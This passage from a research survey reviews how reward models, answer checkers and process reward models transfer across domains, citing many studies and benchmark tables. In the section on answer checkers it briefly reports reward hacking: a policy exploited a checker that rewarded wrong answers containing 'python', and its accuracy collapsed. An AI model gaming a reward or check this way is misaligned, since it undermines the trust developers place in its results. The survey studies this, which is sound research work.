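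Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, with the policy's latest answers as the target domain. After each round of PPO, they adapted the reward model to those answers without labelling any of them. On a test of when to comply with a request and when to refuse it, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts. This offers a way to address the drift in the frozen-reward Atari experiment without sending every new batch of behaviour to a judge, though a single test of refusals is thin evidence.

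### Labels from a stronger model

Pseudo-labelling replaces missing human labels with labels from a model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared it with other ways of adapting two open language models of seven and eight billion parameters. They used five methods of preference training, including DPO and PPO. They adapted the models from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime requests to requests involving violence.

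Their pseudo-labels are fairly crude. A larger teacher model writes a response to each target prompt, and the new preference pair marks that response as better than the one already in the dataset, without any comparison of the two. DPO and similar methods train the policy directly on these pairs. For PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the pairs are first used to train a reward model.

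The effect was very large on news summaries. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-5-nano to compare each summary with a human-written one. "Imitation" means training the model to copy good summaries, without preference pairs.

| Training data | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, original data | 36.1 | 58.1 |
| Reddit, with the teacher's summaries | 44.2 | 62.9 |
| News, with the teacher's summaries | 83.4 | 78.5 |

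*Percentage of news summaries that the judge preferred to the human-written one.*

The middle row separates two possible causes of the gain. Better summaries from the teacher added 5 to 8 points, and using news articles instead of Reddit posts added another 16 to 39. The method also needs little data. With a tenth of the teacher's summaries, imitation scored 83.7% and DPO 77.1%.

Imitation alone scored highest of any method in this test, so most of the benefit seems to come from copying a stronger model's news summaries. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned reward transfers. The approach also depends on having a teacher that can already do the new task well.

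Without pseudo-labels, DPO and GRPO had practically the same win rate on news (58.1% and 58.8%), but DPO did much better on Reddit, the source domain (89.9% against 62.6%). DPO's win rate therefore fell by 31.8 points between Reddit and news, compared with 3.8 points for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that DPO specialises too much in the source domain, but the comparison is misleading because DPO's larger drop comes from its higher score on Reddit.

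Pseudo-labelling made the summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured variety as one minus the summaries' average similarity in meaning. Variety was 0.46 for imitation of the Reddit data and 0.24 for DPO on the same data. With pseudo-labels, it was only 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO and the other methods that learn from fixed pairs, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the summaries from the pseudo-labelled DPO model followed one template, opening with "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argues or advises. The template was about as common in the teacher's summaries, but only 0.2% of human summaries followed it. The judge never penalised the repetition because it was given one summary at a time, and each was fluent.

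A general-purpose judge can also hide part of a transfer gap if its instructions don't cover what readers in the new domain expect. The cooking questions at first seemed to show almost no gap. Karouzos and colleagues then told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, such as those that treated a roast turkey as an engineering problem. The win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the pseudo-labelled model rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

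After pseudo-labelling, nearly all versions of the Llama model responded safely to more than 95% of the requests involving violence, according to an automatic moderation system. The other model, OLMo-3-7B, also reached 95.6% by imitation, but DPO on the same pseudo-labels then lowered its rate to 63.1%.

### Learning from responses before preferences

A reward model usually learns to compare answers only from labelled pairs. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, add an earlier stage without labels. Given a prompt, the model learns to write two different responses one after the other, by minimising

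−log P(response A, response B | prompt)

Before it is trained on preferences, the model is meant to learn how answers to the same prompt vary. In the next stage, it reads a prompt with two responses and predicts a single letter, A or B, for the better one. It judges the two side by side, as Robometer does with videos, instead of scoring them separately. The drawback is that it needs a second answer for comparison even when it has to score only one.

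GRAM also uses label smoothing, which treats every label as only 90% certain. If d is the gap between the model's internal scores for the winner and the loser, the loss becomes

−log σ(d) + 0.1 · d

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, but this loss is lowest at d ≈ 2.2, where the model gives the winner a probability of 90%. It therefore doesn't push the model to keep widening the gap on pairs it already gets right. Verhoeven and colleagues suspected that this continued widening crowds out general learning.

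| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each answer separately | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Compares two answers | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

*Percentage of pairs judged correctly. All three use an eight-billion-parameter Llama backbone and the same 400,000 training pairs from Unified-Feedback.*

On RewardBench, GRAM scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary reward model, but 5.9 of those points came from comparing answers side by side. Most of the rest probably came from GRAM's first stage, in which it learns to write responses, because label smoothing without that stage added only 0.7 points.

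The first stage also reduces the number of labels needed for a new task. With 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy on summarisation, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues gave every model 5,000 labelled summary pairs and varied the 100,000 unlabelled pairs used in the first stage. Accuracy was 56.5% with no first stage, 67.4% with general data without summaries, 71.6% with general data that included some summaries, and 74.7% with summaries only. So more than half of the improvement came from text unrelated to the target task, and the rest came from including summaries.

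In *GRAM-R²*, the successor to GRAM, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to give a reason before its verdict. They first train a separate model to explain a given preference label, using 40,500 examples with human-written feedback from HelpSteer3. This model then writes reasons for a million labelled pairs that had none, and the reward model trains on these pairs. In each of three subsequent rounds of self-training, the reward model labels half a million new pairs, the explaining model writes reasons for those labels, and the reward model trains on the result.

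The explaining model may write a plausible justification for a wrong label. To limit this risk, the researchers take a majority vote over several predictions and discard uncertain ones. With the eight-billion-parameter backbone, GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, while a model trained on the same labelled data to compare answers scored 79.2%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, they scored 81.0% and 76.9% respectively.

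### Which abilities improve with more preference data

Public forums contain far more judgements than anyone could pay for. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) collected 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on other datasets during training.

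With more data, models of every size got steadily better at detecting planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. Improving at recognising correct answers in mathematics, code and other subjects with definite solutions required a large model as well as more data. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests of this kind. The seven-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest didn't improve on any. At all sizes, the models' agreement with the subjective preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4 soon stopped improving and sometimes got worse.

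Length is part of the explanation. Early in training, the model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Further training raised the lower figure and left the higher one about the same, so the model gradually relied less on length. That is an improvement, but it lowers the model's scores when Chatbot Arena users or GPT-4 are the judges, because both tend to favour longer answers. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model scored higher than the middle one, but more training data still brought no improvement on subjective tests. They suspect that the preferences of forum voters and these judges conflict in other ways too, but haven't identified how.

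One result suggests that reward models can transfer well to new domains. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone scored 83.3% on RewardBench, which also covers chat and safety. Training on the same amount of data from all of StackExchange gave 84.4%.

Training on forum data first also helped when human labels were scarce. When the 72-billion-parameter model had only about 7,000 labelled pairs from HelpSteer2, the forum data raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% on RM-Bench's coding pairs and from 64.8% to 66.7% on Chatbot Arena preferences. With 800,000 labelled pairs, the forum data added only about one point on each test.

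In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did get large improvements on subjective preferences, with different data. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public preference collections and kept 26 million. People first verified a small core set under a strict protocol that let them use search engines and run code. Language models labelled further pairs with similar human-verified examples in the prompt, and reward models filtered the rest. The resulting eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model agreed with Chatbot Arena users 77.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor of the same size. It averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where surface cues favour the worse answer, it scored 86.5%.

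Adding more preference pairs did little unless people checked them. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a controlled test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The difference from WorldPM's subjective results may be due as much to the kind of data as to its quality, since chatbot preference data resembles the chatbot benchmarks far more than forum votes do.

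### Criteria written in words

A reward model can't learn from more data which of two reasonable standards applies to a particular request. RewardAnything, a reward model from 2025, receives the standard as a written principle, such as "prefer the shorter answer unless it leaves out a safety warning", alongside the prompt and the candidate answers. Changing the principle changes the ranking without retraining. DeepSeek-GRM, also from 2025, writes its own principles for each request, critiques each answer against them, and then scores the answers.

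With a model like RewardAnything, written principles replace some of the labels, but the user or developer must still know what a good answer is in the new domain and be able to describe it in a few sentences. This is often much easier than labelling thousands of pairs, though the Gran Turismo researchers struggled with it because good sportsmanship is easier to recognise than to define. If the reward model writes the principles instead, nobody has to do this work, but the principles are guesses based on earlier training and may be wrong in exactly the domains where a written standard would be most useful.

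Standard tests show little evidence that self-written principles do better than curated data. A conventional Skywork model matched or beat the results Liu and colleagues list for DeepSeek-GRM on four benchmarks, with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 67.2 | 67.6 |
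| Correctness of answers | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| RMB | 70.3 | 78.1 |

*Percent. The DeepSeek-GRM figures are for its stronger version; RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness.*

However, these benchmarks mostly apply one standard of quality, so they barely test whether a model can adapt to a new one. *RMGAP* tests this directly. Each of its 1,097 cases starts from one task in chat, creative writing, reasoning or safety. Language models write four acceptable answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then writes four versions of the request, each with a different best answer, and two paraphrases of each version.

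Guessing would pick the right answer from the four 25% of the time. The best result, 49.27%, came from Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model asked to rank all four answers. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with eight billion parameters reached 49.16%. The small model was far more stable, giving the same ranking for all three phrasings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the large one. Evidently, a large model that can read instructions won't necessarily apply the criterion in a request consistently.

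The test covered 24 models but not RewardAnything or DeepSeek-GRM, so it doesn't show how well models trained to follow principles would do. The requests also tend to imply the criterion by naming an audience or an occasion, and an explicit principle might be easier to apply. The highest possible score is unclear too, because language models wrote all the requests and answers, people inspected only a fifth of the cases, and there is no human score for comparison.

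### A few examples, or a tool

When a standard is hard to put into words, a few examples might convey it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* (2026) gives the model examples when it judges instead of training it again. The experiments with DIAL suggest that how well this works depends heavily on the model. With ten labelled safety examples in its prompt, the small Gemma model was right only 63% of the time on average. A reward model trained on the same ten examples was right about 84% of the time.

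Stronger models seem to make better use of examples. When Liu and colleagues labelled preference pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2, they retrieved similar human-verified pairs and put them in the language models' prompts. This raised the final reward model's average score by 0.9 points compared with labelling without examples. But people had to verify the examples first, and in a new domain there may be no similar ones to retrieve.

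*RLAR* (2026) picks an existing reward for each query or builds a new one. It might use a program that runs the code for a coding question, and a model of literary taste for a poem. The Skywork project offers indirect evidence that tools are useful, because it measured how much they helped human annotators. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Adding notes, drafted by a language model, on what the user wanted and how to judge the case increased the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, which included search engines and help from other models, increased it to 3.2 points.

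The notes and tools therefore mattered more than human opinion alone. Each domain still needs a suitable tool, and the system has to choose the right one. If it mistakes a question about medical evidence for a request for clear prose, it may apply a good reward to the wrong kind of question.

### How much of the gap these methods close

The fairest comparison is with a reward model trained on labels from the target domain. DIAL closed the whole gap of about four points between English and the three other languages. It closed 57% of the gap for noisy posts, 48% for the ten safety examples and only 14% for the essays, where the task itself changed and the gap was largest. Its gains of three to four points on the other languages and noisy posts are similar to the average loss that Le and colleagues measured when the dataset changed. With 3,000 target labels, GRAM came within 2.2 points of the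 fully supervised model on summarisation.

Most of the larger gains lack such a comparison, and the test data often resemble the training data. GRAM's general training data already contained summaries. GRAM-R² beat a model trained from scratch by 17.1 points when both received 1,000 labelled examples from science and engineering, but those examples came from HelpSteer3, which GRAM-R² had already trained on. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results on other benchmarks.

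Their own eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 96.4% on RewardBench. On RMGAP, where the preferred style changes with the request, it judged 68.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

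## Preference rewards and answer checkers across domains

Training a language model with a reward in one domain can improve its work in domains where the reward was not used. For example, if training on chat prompts made a model reason more carefully in general, its mathematics would improve too. Transfer in this sense is a property of the trained policy, and it depends partly on the reward and partly on what the model could already do.

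### Checking answers against a key

A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer against a known correct one. To train a language model on mathematics this way, a developer collects problems with reference answers, and the policy writes several solutions to each. The verifier extracts the final answer from each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

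Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

No preference labels are needed, but every problem needs a reference answer, and a request for travel advice has none. The checking program can also be narrower than it looks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science, where a correct answer can take more forms. If such errors are random, they shrink the learning signal by the factor

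J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

A checker that accepts 45% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.45, so the policy should still learn, but more slowly. Rewarding wrong answers does more harm if the policy can produce them at will. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Language-model verifiers handle varied formats better but often accept more wrong answers. One accepted about a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

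### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training with a verifier and training with a preference reward model usually use different prompts as well as different rewards, so it is hard to tell which difference causes any transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and rewards separately. Every main run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts repeated 15 times, with the same PPO settings.

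The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests. For the mathematics and web questions, the researchers tried both a verifier and a reward model, the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. The chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score the responses.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
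|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
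| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

*Percent. MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns are win rates against older GPT-4 models in conversation, according to a judge model.*

On MATH500, training on chat did about as well as training on mathematics with a verifier (79.2% against 79.8%), though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of the mixed runs with a different random seed, its MATH500 score changed by two points, so a 0.6-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The verifier may still help on the hardest problems, since the model trained with it scored 14.3% on the AIME, a difficult school competition, compared with 11.7% for the model trained on chat.

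Training on mathematics improved conversation much less than training on chat did. AlpacaEval reached 61.2% after chat training and 29.9% after mathematics with a verifier. A verifier gives a clear explanation and a confusing one the same reward if both end in the right number. Switching to the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the training prompts were competition problems, because answers to those differ in little besides correctness. It added 12.7 points when the prompts were the more varied web questions. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, still scored only 30.3%.

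The size of chat training's conversational advantage depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, chat training scored 21.9% on AlpacaEval, against 8.9%. Chat training also made answers longer, but its lead on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8%).

#### Mixing the two kinds of training

When half of the mathematics prompts were replaced with chat prompts and the reward model scored everything, AlpacaEval rose from 34.3% to 54.0% and MATH500 barely changed. When the verifier scored the mathematics half instead, MATH500 was 2.4 points higher and AlpacaEval 7.5 points lower than with the reward model alone.

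Yin and colleagues also ran the two kinds of training one after the other. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat gave the highest MATH500 score of all, 83.2%, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval. The opposite order gave 80.4% and 52.2%, and the later mathematics training undid some of the conversational gain. These policies had twice as much training as the others, which may account for part of the high MATH500 score.

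### What the reward model already knew

Skywork-Reward-V2 had trained on 26 million varied preference pairs before the experiment began, so it had probably learned a good deal about correct reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels about chat taught the policy mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may encode some aspects of correctness.

This most easily explains why the reward model could replace the verifier on mathematics prompts. It explains less about the chat run, where the reward model rarely scored mathematics, though it may have rewarded careful reasoning about other subjects. Yin and colleagues got similar results with two smaller reward models, but those had learned from the same preference data. A better test would use a reward model trained without mathematics or code.

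### Improvement without an informative reward

The policy may also have had much of the ability already. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older model specialised in mathematics, with several deliberately bad rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | +24.1 |
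| Coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

*Percentage points.*

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math by coin toss raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Part of the reason may be that the model wrote Python code to work through problems more often, though it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its solutions before training and in over 90% afterwards. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% code would have added about 8 points, and going to 100% would have added under 12. The switch to code therefore explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain by itself.

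In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that ignores further changes to a word's probability once it has moved too far in one update. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20% without passing 100%, so the rule never blocks an increase, but it blocks decreases below 72%. Random rewards push the word up and down equally often, and the rule removes only some of the downward pushes. Common habits therefore become more common, which helps if the habits are good.

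Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math had memorised some of the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that bad rewards prompt the model to retrieve stored answers. Results from Shao and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Wrong-answer and random rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, no substitute for correct answers added more than 4.5. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that bad rewards can help even without memorised answers.

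In Shao and colleagues' tests, bad rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Results depend on the stage of training as well as the model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested correct and random rewards on versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its development. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, while some late ones reached high accuracy with random rewards.

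### How much this explains

Yin and colleagues also used a Qwen model and a 20% clipping limit, but they didn't include a run with random rewards. Several of their results suggest that training mainly brought out existing ability, making the model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. After one pass through the chat prompts, a policy scored 77.2% on MATH500 and had made about three quarters of its eventual gain. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the untrained model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once and the chat-trained model solved 36.7%, a much smaller relative difference than with one attempt (7.7% against 11.7%).

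Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues attribute the MATH500 gain to a drop in reasoning errors, from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% with chat training. But they counted endless repetition and restatements of the problem as reasoning errors, and an untrained model is prone to both. Programming scores are even more sensitive to format. The HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass of mathematics training, and was above 80% four passes later.

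Their runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are a useful check, since bad rewards rarely help Llama models.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.6 | 20.8 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 23.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 42.6 | 23.0 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 |

Chat training again matched training with the verifier on mathematics, but both gains were small. The 3.6-point gain from chat training is only 18 more correct answers out of 500 problems, which could be largely chance. This Llama model had already been through instruction training, which may have left few easy gains.

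The large improvement in mathematics therefore seems to depend mostly on the Qwen starting model. The conversational result is better supported, because it appeared in both model families and the runs compared differed only in their prompts and rewards. A mathematics verifier isn't enough to make a good conversational model, but a broad preference reward can bring out mathematical ability that the model already has.

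### Scoring reasoning steps outside mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole. Developers often use these scores to choose among finished solutions. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and selects the answer with the highest total. With a process reward model, a solution's score is often that of its weakest step. If three solutions with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give answer A, and two with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give answer B, ordinary majority voting selects A, but weighted voting selects B by 1.7 to 0.7.

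Most process reward models are trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. With 16 solutions per question, the best mathematics model improved on ordinary voting by 4.8 points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by only 0.35 in law and 0.2 in history. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) measured transfer more directly. On flawed solutions, the same mathematics model was right 45.5% of the time in mathematics, 14.0% in medicine and 13.2% in biology. Adding step labels from formal planning problems raised the biology figure to 18.4%, but the model then rejected more correct solutions.

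#### Training on many subjects

Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM on about 84,000 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions from all the subjects. In law, it improved on ordinary voting by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the best mathematics model in the same test. Variety in the training data mattered as well as familiarity with the question format, since a model trained on a random sample of the data did better than one trained on an equal amount of mathematics, even on mathematics questions.

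A larger language model labeled the steps, so people didn't have to. But the model needed the reference answer to each question and definitions of good and bad steps. Without both, its agreement with human checkers on solutions it had marked correct fell from 83% to 7%. This kind of multi-domain training therefore still depends on questions with known answers in many domains.

*ContextPRM* (2025) reused VersaPRM's solutions but trained the model to judge whether each step follows properly from the one before. In nine subjects far from mathematics, it improved on ordinary voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. In mathematics, it did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. Versions trained on a single subject also transferred. The one trained only on psychology gained 3.6 points on average, and the one trained only on history gained 1.2.

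The paper's explanation is that the model learned a logic common to all subjects. That may be part of the reason, but the new labels also mark factual errors as bad steps. In one of the paper's success cases, the model correctly rejects the claim that breaking down fatty acids requires biotin, and recognising that error takes knowledge of biochemistry.

*MedPRMBench* (2026) offers another hint that mathematics is an unusually narrow source of step labels. The best mathematics model it tested caught 31.7% of errors in medical reasoning, while a model trained on medical steps scored 55.3 on a mathematics benchmark. That score is close to the 56.5 of one model trained on human-labelled mathematics steps, though well below the best mathematics model's 73.1. The medical model probably benefited from its backbone, Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics.

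#### Steps or whole answers

Scoring individual steps may transfer badly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained step-scoring and whole-answer models on the same backbones. When both types gave a score directly, the step scorers had an advantage in mathematics but not across the 14 MMLU-Pro categories. The most reliable model overall wrote a short check of the whole solution before giving a verdict.

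Length is one reason, because a longer solution gives the model more chances to reject a correct step. If a model judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept every step of a correct four-step solution 81% of the time, but it will do so for a correct 20-step solution only 36% of the time. Solutions in the less mathematical subjects also tended to be long, and some corrected an early mistake later on, but a step scorer usually rejects a solution that contains such a mistake. Step labels are also noisier outside mathematics, since a language model has to write them. However, checking the whole answer in words took about 100 times as long as scoring it directly.

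These tests use the reward only to choose among existing solutions. Training a policy against a process reward model is riskier. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%.

### Reward models for agents

A language-model agent acts in an environment over many steps, for example by searching a shop's website for a product. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on three such tasks and tested it on those and six others. An eight-billion-parameter Llama agent explored each training task many times, branching from earlier states. Each state's value was the average final result of the attempts that passed through it, and the reward model learned to predict that value. Nobody labelled individual steps, but the method needed a score for each attempt from the training environments.

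At test time, an eight-billion-parameter agent made five attempts and the reward model picked one, which raised the agent's average score from 52.7 to 61.5. The gain was larger when the same reward model, without further training, guided a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent.

| Task | Used to train the reward model | 70B agent alone | With AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop | Yes | 63.4 | 69.5 |
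| Alfworld | Yes | 63.4 | 86.9 |
| Sciworld | Yes | 51.1 | 78.8 |
| BabyAI | No | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| Jericho | No | 31.7 | 43.0 |
| PDDL | No | 64.1 | 67.9 |
| Maze | No | 76.0 | 96.0 |
| ToolQuery | No | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| ToolOperation | No | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Overall, weighted by test size | | 62.4 | 74.9 |

The reported overall gain of 12.6 points shows that a reward model can transfer from a weaker agent's behaviour to a stronger agent's, but it overstates the transfer to new tasks. A simple average of the table's rounded gains is about 19 points for the three training tasks and 8 for the six held-out ones. The largest held-out gain was in the maze task, whose scores suggest a test of only about 25 mazes. BabyAI, another held-out task, resembles two of the training tasks.

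Still, the reward model transferred much better than a policy. When Xia and colleagues trained a policy on Webshop alone, its score fell by 34 points on Alfworld and 44 on Sciworld. A reward model trained on Webshop alone raised the scores on those tasks by 6 and 16 points. A trained policy tends to repeat actions from its training task even where they don't apply, whereas a reward model only has to choose among attempts made by a general agent.

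The reward model did not transfer beyond agent tasks. Using it to choose among five solutions changed the score from 81.1 to 79.1 on one mathematics test and from 48.4 to 49.2 on another. One would expect much the same result from picking a solution at random, although Xia and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the reward model has acquired general reasoning ability.

More recent work avoids training a reward model for agents. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, ask a general model one yes-or-no question about each step and add its answers to the reward for the final result. This improved a small agent's success by over 20 points on Alfworld and over 10 on Webshop compared with GRPO alone. Someone still has to write one question for each environment, which is far less work than labelling steps, and the environment must report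 whether the agent succeeded.
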